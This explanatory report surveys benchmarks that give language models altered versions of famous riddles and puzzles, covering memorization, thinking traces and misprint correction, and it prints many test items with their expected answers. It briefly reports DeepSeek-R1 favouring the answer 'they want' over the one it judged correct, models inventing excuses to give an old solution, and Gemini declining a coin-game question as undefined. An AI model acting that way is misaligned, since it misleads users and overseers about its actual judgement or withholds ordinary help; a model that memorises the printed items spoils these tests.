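Earlier informal tests mostly used altered riddles, where a wrong answer can be the memorized solution to the original riddle. In May 2024 a programmer set up the best-known collection, *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), on the code-sharing site GitHub. It contains dozens of well-known puzzles and thought experiments, many contributed by other users, with changes that make the usual answer wrong or unnecessary.

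One riddle involves a 6-litre jug, a 12-litre jug and the request "I want to measure exactly 4 liters." The familiar version has jugs of 3 and 5 litres. The solver fills the 5-litre jug and pours from it into the 3-litre jug until the smaller jug is full, which leaves 2 litres in the larger one. The solver then empties the small jug, pours the 2 litres into it and refills the large jug. Topping up the small jug takes 1 litre, leaving 4 litres in the large jug.

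The same steps fail with the new jugs. Filling the 12-litre jug and pouring from it into the 6-litre jug leaves 6 litres. When these go into the emptied small jug, they fill it completely. The large jug, once refilled, has nowhere to pour and still holds 12 litres. No other sequence works either. Filling, emptying or pouring always leaves each jug with an amount of the form

$$6a + 12b = 6(a + 2b)$$

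for some whole numbers $a$ and $b$. Every such amount is a multiple of 6, and 4 is not, so the right answer is that the task is impossible. In November 2024 cpldcpu noted that no model had yet responded properly. The January 2025 version says that most models try various combinations of filling and emptying without asking whether the task is possible at all.

Another item reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three doors hides a car. The player picks a door, the host opens a different one that has no car, and the player may switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three. In the altered version, two doors hide cars and one hides a donkey, and the host opens a door with a car. Now the first pick is a car two times in three, so the player should stay. According to cpldcpu, most models recommended a strategy that makes winning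 the donkey more likely.

River crossings appear repeatedly in the collection. In one, the farmer has the usual wolf, goat and cabbage, but the question is only how to get the goat across, which takes one trip. All the models that cpldcpu had tried gave the long solution to the full puzzle. In another, the wolf is a vegetarian and the farmer has to get the cabbage to it. Nobody needs to cross the river, yet many models added a crossing. Such answers are better evidence of recall than an ordinary mistake would be, because they solve a problem that the user didn't pose, and a slip in working out how to move one goat would not produce steps for moving the cabbage.

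The altered surgeon riddle leaves even less to work out. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the father dies. The surgeon sees the boy and refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is his mother, and the riddle catches people who assume that surgeons are men. A popular alteration states that the surgeon is the boy's father and then asks how the surgeon is related to the boy. The stock answer, "his mother", contradicts the question. Because the right answer is in the question, the puzzle's difficulty can't explain why a model gets it wrong.

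cpldcpu reports that performance on the collection has steadily improved, especially since o1, and credits thinking models' traces with letting them correct earlier mistakes. But another user, who later rewrote the test code, found that thinking seemed to make DeepSeek V3.2 worse. With thinking off, V3.2 scored 50.1%, about the same as Kimi K2 with thinking on. Some runs had timed out, though, which lowered the scores of several freely downloadable models.

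### Vellum's 28 puzzles

Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, ran a similar test on thinking models in early 2025. Its article, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, used 28 well-known puzzles with changes that made them trivial. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini got about 50–55% right, and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model did best. o1 always writes a trace, so its failures can't come from thinking being off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with thinking on or off, and the article is less clear about which setting it used.

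Vellum's comparison of the OpenAI scores to a coin flip is a poor one, because the questions asked for things like the fewest crossings or the best way to match switches to bulbs, which a coin could not answer. The small number of puzzles is a bigger problem. A score of 15 out of 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 70%, so the test can't rank models that scored within a few puzzles of each other.

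The most revealing answer is to a riddle in which a farmer's boat has three secure compartments, so he can take the wolf, the goat and the cabbage across in one trip. The reply from o1 described the compartments as keeping the three from harming one another on board. But it still gave the usual seven crossings, on the grounds that the farmer couldn't leave the wrong pair alone on a shore. It didn't mention taking all three at once, which would leave nothing on the shore. A test that only checked whether the reply mentioned the compartments would have missed this failure.

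Other models did more than recite. DeepSeek-R1 had to find the fastest of six horses in as few races as possible, with no limit on how many could run together. It worked out that one race would do, but then raised the concern that the puzzle must intend a limit of five. In another riddle, a tree grows from 2 kg to 3 kg in a pot with 10 kg of soil, and the question is how much soil remains. R1 noted that most of a tree's mass comes from air and water, which makes 10 kg the better answer, but leaned towards 9 kg because "that's what they want". It apparently tried to guess the expected answer, as if the riddle were an exam question.

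### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is the most systematic of these informal efforts. Its multiple-choice questions test understanding of space, time and social situations, and some are trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers 213 questions five times, with six options per question, and the score is the average. Guessing would give about 17%. Ordinary models are told to think step by step, while OpenAI's o-series thinking models are not, since they write a trace anyway. The benchmark therefore doesn't compare answers given with and without thinking.

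The early thinking model o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench. Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 76.4%, and Claude Fable, the top model on the latest version of the SimpleBench page, reached 81.9%. SimpleBench puts the human baseline at 83.7% and concludes that people still outperform every model. That baseline comes from nine people, who according to Epoch AI answered only some of the questions. Claude Fable's score alone has a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points, because the test has only 213 questions. The 1.8-point gap is too small to establish that people are ahead.

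The rise from 41.7% is much too large to be noise, so newer models have got better at a broad range of questions, most of which never became famous. But the authors wrote the questions to be hard for models of the time, and the total score mixes trick questions with ordinary ones about space or social cues, so a model could improve a lot without getting any better at noticing that a familiar question has changed.

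### Riddles with more than one right answer

A model can also fail because the tester's answer is wrong or too narrow. *Misguided Attention* includes a knights-and-knaves puzzle, labelled "easy", in which A says that B is a knave and B says that A is a liar. The solver has to determine who is who. If A is a knight, then B is a knave and B's accusation is false. If A is a knave, then B is a knight and B's accusation is true. Both assignments are consistent, so a model that says the puzzle has no unique solution is right, and one that confidently names the knight is guessing.

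Vellum's bridge puzzle has a subtler problem. In the original, four people with one torch must cross a rickety bridge that holds two at a time. Vellum leaves out the limit and expects an answer of 10 minutes, the time the slowest person needs if all four walk together. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both put the limit back in, probably from memory. But the altered version still stresses that the bridge is old and rickety, so a careful person might also hesitate to send four people over it at once.

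In another of Vellum's questions, Bob faces three boxes and doesn't know what is in them. Colin knows that one will explode, one contains five dollars and one is empty. Vellum answers that Bob shouldn't open any, because he has a one in three chance of killing himself. DeepSeek-R1 answered that he should open the box with the money, because the reader knows which one it is. The answers differ on whether "should" depends on what Bob knows or on the facts. Vellum's reading, that it depends on what Bob knows, is more natural. But Bob doesn't know that any box is dangerous either, so the one in three risk doesn't quite explain why he shouldn't open one.

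Small changes in wording can also affect answers when the meaning is clear. In July 2024, many leading models answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. According to cpldcpu, they did not make this mistake with slightly different decimals, such as 9.12. This sensitivity fits the surface-cue account, and it means that testing only one wording can make a model look much better or much worse than it is.

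### After a riddle spreads

Once a riddle becomes famous, a model may answer it correctly because it has read about it, and a model with web access can do so immediately. *The Car Wash Test* reports that Gemini 3 Fast gave a good answer but already knew about the test from the web. On a site that Opper later built, where many models answer and debate the same question, one reply explained that most models fail the "car wash test" by fixating on distance, and named Claude Opus 4.6 among the rare models that get it right. Another reply cited the success of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 as confirmation that the user should drive. The models that wrote these replies could have learned the answer from Opper's published results.

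Training spreads the answer more slowly and leaves fewer signs. A model trained on text from after February 2026 may have seen the question many times, along with explanations of why "walk" is wrong. Three Claude models passed Horrocks's test in adaptive mode, and he acknowledges that he couldn't tell whether they reasoned better or had seen the question before. On the recall account, a model trained on a famous riddle simply learns a new stock answer. Later failures are therefore more informative than later successes, because a model that still answers "walk" has failed despite any help from the publicity.

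In May 2026, 21 of Horrocks's 51 new runs were outright failures. DeepSeek R1 had failed in April and passed in May, which he attributes to an update by DeepSeek. He may well be right, but he ran each test once, and a model with a steady 50% success rate would fail and then pass a quarter of the time. GPT-5.4 failed his version both with thinking on and with it off, yet it answered "drive" to the 50-metre version on Opper's debate site. The wording may explain the difference, or the other models' arguments may have helped.

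Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the car wash question on the models of late 2026, so we don't know whether they still fail variants of it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek recommending a walk when the user wants to "get my car washed", though the replies may be older than the paper. A better test of a model that now answers "drive" would change the facts so that "drive" is wrong. For example, the car could already be at the car wash, and the owner could either walk or take a second car to collect it. A model that had only learned the new stock answer would still answer "drive". Researchers have since run controlled experiments with pairs of questions like these.

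## Experiments on altered versions of famous riddles

An altered riddle is more informative when the tester also gives the model the original. If a model solves the original but fails an easier version, a general weakness at puzzles can't explain the failure. Since 2025 several research teams have built sets of such pairs, and they agree that models do worse on the altered version, even when the change makes the puzzle trivial. It is less clear how much thinking narrows the gap, or whether giving the original riddle's answer is always unreasonable.

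### Thirty riddles without their tricks

Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the straightforward answer became the right one. One original riddle asks how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so he simply left the day after he arrived. Another original asks how three girls sharing one umbrella all stayed dry, and the answer is that it wasn't raining. The altered version gives the girls three umbrellas on a rainy day.

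The team asked nine models all 60 questions ten times each, which produced 5,400 answers. It instructed the models to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The team also recruited 100 people through the university's participant pool. Each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and all nine models did worse on the altered versions. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right. Models relied on a trick, rather than taking the question at face value, in 49.7% of their answers to altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for people. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% used an unnecessary trick.

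The cowboy riddle also shows why these answers are hard to score. Before the experiment, the team planned to accept only one answer to each riddle. But a cowboy who arrives just after midnight on Sunday can sleep until morning and leave the same day, whatever his horse is called. Another answer to the altered version, that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday, is odd but still fits the facts. Both answers are wrong under strict scoring but right under the permissive scoring used for the figures above.

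The scoring method made the most difference to people's results on the original riddles, which were 36.7% under strict scoring and 50.5% under permissive scoring. The models' gap was somewhat wider under strict scoring, but the contrast between models and people appeared under both methods. Permissive scoring is fairer, but it hides some of the behaviour the experiment was meant to detect, because a model can mention the horse in its answer to the altered riddle and still get the point.

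A few pairs work less well than the cowboy pair. One original reads "Railroad Crossing, look out for the cars. Can you spell that without any R's?" The trick is to spell the word "that". In the altered version, the spelling must have no T's. Both the word "that" and the full sentence contain a T, so the answer is no whether the question is read as a trick or literally. Pairs like this make the results slightly less clear, but they are too few to produce a gap of 34 points.

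The comparison with people has a more serious weakness. The team dropped eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants were mostly seeing the riddles for the first time. Like the control group in Luchins's water-jar experiment, they had no stock answer to resist. The models had very probably read many of the riddles and their solutions. The experiment doesn't show how well people would do on altered versions of riddles they already know.

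### Remembering the original

To find out which riddles the models knew, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original and asked it to continue exactly. For the cowboy riddle, that means "A cowboy rode into town on Sunday, he". The team then compared the model's continuation with the real one, using a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both:

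$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{length of the shared sequence}}{\text{words in the model's text} + \text{words in the real text}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model reproduced the text word for word, and the team counted scores of 0.8 or higher as nearly verbatim. This test is so demanding that a model can fail it while obviously knowing the riddle. For example, in another version of the cowboy riddle, he stays for three days and leaves on Friday. A model that continued with "stayed for three days and rode out on Friday. How is this possible?" would share nine words with the real text and score 18/25, or 0.72.

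| Model | Originals right | Altered riddles right | Originals completed nearly verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
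| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |

Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that remembered more riddles did worse on the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered the car wash question correctly in all ten of Opper's runs, came last.

The same pattern appears in individual riddles. Fascendini and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences in the language models' ability and the riddles' difficulty. When a language model's recall of an original riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. This would lower a 50% chance of solving the altered version to about 43%.

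The recall account predicts this result, but the general-procedures account has trouble explaining it. If a model worked out each answer from the question, accurate recall of the original riddle should not make it do worse on the altered version. However, the effect is moderate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually detects the change even though it recalls the originals as well as any other model.

### Whether the Princeton models were thinking

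Fascendini and colleagues state that no response in their experiment used thinking. They switched thinking off for Qwen3.5, because its thinking runs kept timing out, and used each provider's default settings for the other models. Their statement is hard to accept for the two Gemini Pro models. Users can't switch thinking off on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably produced traces too, since Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) classify it as a thinking model in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. Google provides summaries of traces only on request, so a researcher could easily receive the answers without any sign that the model had been thinking.

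The results with thinking are mixed, if both Gemini Pro models were using it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86.0% of the altered riddles right, by far the best score, and used a trick on only about 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 47.0%, no better than most of the other models. Thinking may have helped the newer model, but it wasn't enough to give the older one a high score.

Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models' average on the altered riddles falls to about 46%. Most of the study's evidence therefore comes from models that had to answer immediately and explain their answer in one sentence. It is good evidence of how these models first respond, but weak evidence about thinking models, which can first think of the horse and then reconsider.

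### Thinking models on altered puzzles

Three other studies include models that were certainly thinking. Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected 97 well-known logic puzzles and wrote a trivial version of each, called an "unpuzzle". In one of the original puzzles, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third toggles every third one, and so on, which leaves 10 lockers open. The unpuzzle stops after the second person, so 50 are open, but a Gemini model still answered 10.

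Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested models on 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The benchmark, RoR-Bench, also has 57 pairs with images. The researchers ran every text problem five times and used GPT-4o to mark the answers.

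*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. In one classic, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise, which is two of the eight possible patterns, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants pick clockwise, so the chance is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4 to the variant.

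| Test | Thinking model | Originals right | Altered versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpuzzles | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| | o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| RoR-Bench | o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| | o3-mini | 86.0% | 24.9% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| Phantom Recall | o3 | no figure | 59.7% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | no figure | 58.4% |
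| | Claude Sonnet 4 | no figure | 54.4% |

Thinking doesn't prevent these failures, but the thinking models did much better than the others on the unpuzzles. Among the others, GPT-4o got 19.6% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, got 48.5%. The thinking models had no such advantage on RoR-Bench. GPT-4.5, which isn't a thinking model, got 26.6% of the altered problems right, about as many as they did. When Yan and colleagues ran two models both ways, turning thinking on changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 26.8% to 25.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 21.4% to 23.8%.

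Phantom Recall, by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, compared a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" model from each of three companies, but these were different products, not one model with thinking switched on and off. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4o by 30 percentage points. It solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 8 points, solving 37 puzzles that the older model missed and missing 25 that it solved. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

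The paper says that models score near-perfectly on the unaltered puzzles and that people do better on the altered ones, but it gives accuracy figures only for models on altered puzzles. Some of the altered puzzles are also not easy. In one, a man on a hot, rainy day calls his dog from across a river, and the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The usual answer is that the river was frozen, but the expected answer here is that the dog is bald. The new answer also depends on a trick, so a model could get it wrong without drawing on the original.

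### Why the scores differ so much

The same models did far worse on RoR-Bench than on the unpuzzles. On RoR-Bench, o1 scored 30%, compared with 60% on the unpuzzles. This is partly because 32 of RoR-Bench's 158 altered problems have no solution, and models hardly ever give that as their answer. But without those 32, o1's score would rise only to about 34%. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the teams chose and changed their problems. Yan and colleagues told their problem writers to keep the wording as close as possible to the original while making the altered problem require a completely different idea.

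The way the puzzles were selected also makes the gaps between scores on original and altered puzzles look larger than they would be in a random sample. Malek and colleagues asked the people writing unpuzzles to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to change the puzzle again if the models didn't, which lowers scores on the altered puzzles. Yan and colleagues picked originals that leading models could already solve, which raises scores on the originals.

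The content of the wrong answers is harder to explain by selection. Malek and colleagues had people read the models' solutions to the unpuzzles and look for steps or assumptions from the original puzzles. These appeared in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and 32 of those 38 ended in a wrong answer. Since o1 got about 39 unpuzzles wrong, roughly four in five of its errors contained this material. In 22 cases it gave almost exactly the original solution. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro are similar. The team left o3 and DeepSeek-R1 out of this analysis because those models often gave only a final answer.

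One of these solutions is for an altered version of the classic Linda problem. The original describes Linda's student activism and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is a bank teller, because adding a condition can't make something more likely. The altered version, or unpuzzle, states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement, so the second option is certain. But o1 chose the bank teller and gave a long explanation of why two things together can't be more probable than one of them.

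Old material can also lead to a right answer. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, and both changes have the same effect on a remainder, so the three stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, which have equal remainders.

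The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon. The purple and yellow chameleons can simply pair off, and they all turn maroon. Instead of pointing this out, o1 defined a quantity that no meeting can change,

$$S = P + 2Y \pmod 3,$$

where $P$ and $Y$ are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons. It found that $S$ is 0 at the start and would also be 0 if all the chameleons were maroon, and it concluded that this ending is possible. But the argument shows only that $S$ doesn't rule it out. The answer is correct and the reasoning has a gap, which a test that marked only final answers would miss.

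### The same logic in different words

The general-procedures account predicts that a model will do about as well on an altered riddle as on an unfamiliar puzzle with the same logic. Malek and colleagues tested this with 64 of their unpuzzles whose answers were numbers or simple categories. They had models rewrite each one in a new setting and checked the results. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off just as the purple and yellow chameleons did.

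All nine models did better on the reworded versions. The gain was 19 points for GPT-4o, which went from 33% to 52%. The thinking models gained less:

| Thinking model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |

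This supports the recall account, since the logic is the same and only the resemblance to a famous puzzle has changed. But the gains are small enough that how the team selected the puzzles could matter. With 64 puzzles, o3's five-point gain is about three puzzles. The team chose the unpuzzles because large models failed them, and kept a reworded version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. Both choices would favour the reworded versions even if the wording made no difference.

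The scores on the reworded versions are also surprisingly low. If familiar wording were the only problem, a model should easily solve the puzzle about football fans, yet o1 still got 41% of these supposedly trivial puzzles wrong. The reworded puzzles may still resemble the originals closely enough to trigger the old solution, or o1 may be unreliable on short logic questions of this kind, famous or not.

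The Alice in Wonderland problem is relevant to the second possibility because it has no well-known answer to recall. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Malek and colleagues mention the problem among the simple questions that advanced models can still get wrong. Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 paper, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. They posed it with different numbers of brothers and sisters.

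The new numbers don't make the problem harder, since the solver always adds one to the number of sisters. A model that applied this rule reliably should do equally well on every version. Thinking models do better than earlier models, but their accuracy still fluctuates between equivalent versions. These failures can't come from reciting a famous solution. They are closer to what McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers, where the content of a task affected accuracy even though the method stayed the same. They are also evidence against the strongest version of the general-procedures account, which predicts that accuracy should differ between versions only because of mistakes in the working.

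### Questions with no solution

One of the 32 unsolvable problems in RoR-Bench is to find the odd ball using an inaccurate balance. The correct response is to say that the problem has no solution.

Thinking models rarely gave the correct response. Out of 160 answers each (32 problems, five runs), o1 was correct 22 times and DeepSeek-R1 only 5 times. GPT-4.5, which is not a thinking model, was correct 21 times. Yan and colleagues compare this behavior to the effect of a device in Cixin Liu's novel *The Dark Forest* that implants a belief no evidence can change. For the models, the belief would be that every problem has a solution.

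How developers train thinking models may contribute to this. Problems with checkable answers, like the ones DeepSeek used, nearly all have a solution, so a model gets little practice at saying that there is none. But GPT-4o did about as badly as o3-mini (5.6% against 6.3%), so this failure doesn't depend on that kind of training.

### Reading an altered riddle as a misprint

A more charitable explanation for many of these failures is that the model treats the changed word as a typing mistake, which a good assistant would look past. Someone who sends a famous riddle with one word changed may have meant to send the original, in which case the original answer is the helpful one.

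How reasonable this is depends on how likely the mistake is. A reader who sees the altered text should compare two possibilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{usual riddle meant} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{altered riddle meant} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{usual})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{altered})} \times \frac{P(\text{usual})}{P(\text{altered})}$$

Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who send something like the cowboy riddle want the usual version, and that one in 1,000 of those would accidentally type "Monday" for the last "Sunday". People who want the altered version always type "Monday". The ratio of slips to deliberate changes is then 0.001 × 99, or about 0.1, so there is only a 9% chance that "Monday" was a slip. If one in 50 made that slip, the chance would be 66%. The objection is therefore stronger for some items than others. In the ant riddle, "randomly pick the clockwise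 direction" does sound like a mistake, because picking at random makes little sense with only one option. One model wrote in its answer that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

A related argument holds that expecting a trick is rational. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still don't check whether the question needs one. That describes the behaviour fairly but doesn't show that it is a mistake, because a reader who corrects misprints will sometimes change text that was already correct.

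Their results also don't settle whether models treat altered riddles as misprints. The people in the study rarely did, but most of them didn't know the originals, so they had nothing to correct the text to. The memory test doesn't settle it because a model can only treat a riddle as a misprint if it knows the original, so the misprint explanation also predicts that models will do worse on altered versions of riddles they remember well. The prompt also asked for one definitive answer, and the scoring marked a model wrong if it gave an answer for each reading.

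In a better test, Yan and colleagues repeated their experiment but told the model that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that it should follow their literal meaning. If models had been correcting supposed misprints, this warning should have stopped most of them.

The warning helped only a little. On the altered problems, o1 rose from 29.9% to 41.0%, o3-mini from 24.9% to 31.0% and DeepSeek-R1 from 22.7% to 26.3%. The warning closed about a fifth of the gap between original and altered problems for o1, and about a tenth on average across all the models. When Yan and colleagues also showed the model the original problem and its solution for comparison, o1 reached 49.4% but R1 only 29.0%.

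A problem about a boat suggests that some of the models' difficulty is in detecting the change. The boat does 15 km/h in still water, and the current runs at 3 km/h. In the original version, the boat sails downstream for 8 hours, covers 18 × 8 = 144 km, and needs 12 hours to return at 12 km/h. In the altered version, it drifts downstream for 8 hours and covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km, so the return takes 2 hours. When the problem used only "drifting" or only "floating", o1 still answered 12 hours. It detected the change when the problem used both words. The model may have overlooked the single word, or it may have treated it as a misprint, which is less plausible when there are two.

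Unsolvable problems give a reader the most reason to suspect a misprint, since people don't usually ask for the impossible. On these problems, the warning roughly doubled o1's score, from 13.8% to 26.9%, and adding an example of another unsolvable problem raised it to 41.3%. R1 reached only 11.3% with both. The warning was not ideal here, however, because a model told that a problem is "guaranteed to be correct" might assume that it has a solution.

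Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried stronger instructions. They told models to read the puzzle twice, not to use memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations, and to do a check at the end. This raised the accuracy of five small, freely downloadable models by 5 to 10 percentage points. The best of them, a Qwen model, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. Because the instructions also covered how to work through a puzzle, some of this improvement may have nothing to do with misprints.

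Other mistakes don't look like corrections. Malek and colleagues describe o1 answering a puzzle about socks with the solution to a different sock puzzle, and no plausible typing error could connect that solution to the question. They also found models that acknowledged a change to a river-crossing puzzle, then made up a weak excuse for giving the old solution anyway. In another well-known riddle, a condemned man has to choose between rooms that contain fires, gunmen and lions that haven't eaten in three years, so the lions are dead. Phantom Recall changes the three years to three days. One model still chose the lions' room and explained that after three days without food the lions would probably be dead, which it would have had no need to argue if it had taken "days" for a misprint.

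So misprint correction probably explains some failures, especially where the altered wording is odd, but only a small part of the gap in the thinking models that Yan and colleagues tested. Training models to take every word literally would cause errors of its own. With the warning in place, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. One of those problems describes a coin game and asks whether it is fair. Gemini replied that the problem could not be answered because it hadn't defined "fair".

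## Paired tests of unstated requirements

A hidden-requirement riddle usually has no famous original to compare it with. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each question with a similar one in which the requirement doesn't apply. In one question, someone needs a car washed before a road trip, and the car wash is five minutes away. In the other, the person wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash counter. Most people would drive in the first case and walk in the second.

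The comparison is needed because a model that answers "drive" for every errand would get a perfect score on Opper's test, which asked only about washing the car. It would also answer "drive" for the person collecting a gift card.

### Selectivity

Li and colleagues call the version with the requirement Active and the version without it Removed. Let $p_A$ be the share of a model's answers to Active questions that choose the action the requirement calls for, such as driving. Let $p_R$ be the share of its answers to Removed questions that choose the same action. Selectivity is the difference between them:

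$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Choosing that action is right for an Active question and wrong for a Removed one, so the model's average accuracy over the two versions, called balanced accuracy, is

$$\frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

A model that always outputs "drive" has $p_A = p_R = 1$. Its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

On CORE-100, the most carefully built of the study's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had a $p_A$ of 1.00 and a $p_R$ of 0.18, for a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. GPT-5.4 had a $p_A$ of 0.92 and a $p_R$ of 0.31, for a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.81. The human raters had a $p_A$ of 0.96 and a $p_R$ of 0.10, for a selectivity of about 0.87 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.93. Opus 4.6 acted on requirements that weren't there nearly twice as often as the human raters did, although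 it looks better than them at noticing requirements if only the Active questions are counted.

Selectivity counts both kinds of error equally, although their consequences usually differ. Walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed, while driving there to collect a gift card wastes a little petrol. An adviser who wasn't sure what the user meant might reasonably recommend driving, which would lower the adviser's selectivity. Some of the models' errors on Removed questions may therefore reflect caution rather than a failure to notice that the requirement was gone.

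### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues first tested the car wash question on seven models that anyone can download, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both in this question and in one about going out for coffee. As the distance grows, the advice about coffee should change from walking to driving, but the advice about the car wash should always be to drive.

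The models did not write an answer. Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" straight after the prompt and calculated how likely each answer was to come next:

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. A score of 2.2, for example, makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive".

If the requirement decided the answer, the car wash curve would be roughly flat and below zero at every distance. Instead, in every model it fell with distance much as the coffee curve did (correlations of 0.80 or higher), though it was lower. Qwen3-32B, for example, first preferred driving at 5 km for coffee and at 2 km for the car wash. The requirement had some effect, but the model still preferred walking to a car wash 1 km away. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking to the car wash. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every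 distance, though the strength of its preference also varied with distance.

A sloping curve can be reasonable, because the car might already be at the car wash, in which case distance matters. But walking is the better advice at 100 metres only if that is quite likely.

The results were similar for a petrol station and a tyre shop, but the requirement had more influence in some other sweeps. When the question was how to get a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose correctly at every distance. When a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the user needed, five of six chose correctly at every price. So even these models' first inclinations don't always follow the surface cue.

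An earlier version of the paper emphasised that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. These ratios match the results of replacing "just 100m away" with "100km away" and the car wash with buying a coffee. When Li and colleagues used vaguer replacements, the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 18.7. The current version treats the ratios only as a rough ranking.

The sweeps reveal little about models that are allowed to think, because scoring the word straight after "Final:" leaves no room for a reasoning trace. They also poorly predict what the same models write when they can answer normally. For Qwen3.5-27B, walking scored higher than driving in every wording of the car wash, petrol station and tyre questions, but the model got 78% right on a broader set of questions about things that have to be present. For GPT-OSS-120B, driving scored higher in all six wordings of the car wash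 question, but the model got only 32% right on the broader set.

### Five hundred questions

That broader set is part of the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which Li and colleagues built to test whether the failure extends beyond car washes. It has 500 prompts, including 142 Active questions and 141 Removed ones. The misleading cue may be that something is close, quick or cheap, or that its name sounds right for the job. Li and colleagues asked 14 models each question ten times, and another model graded the answers.

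| Kind of requirement | Example | Active answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The store is already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station won't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

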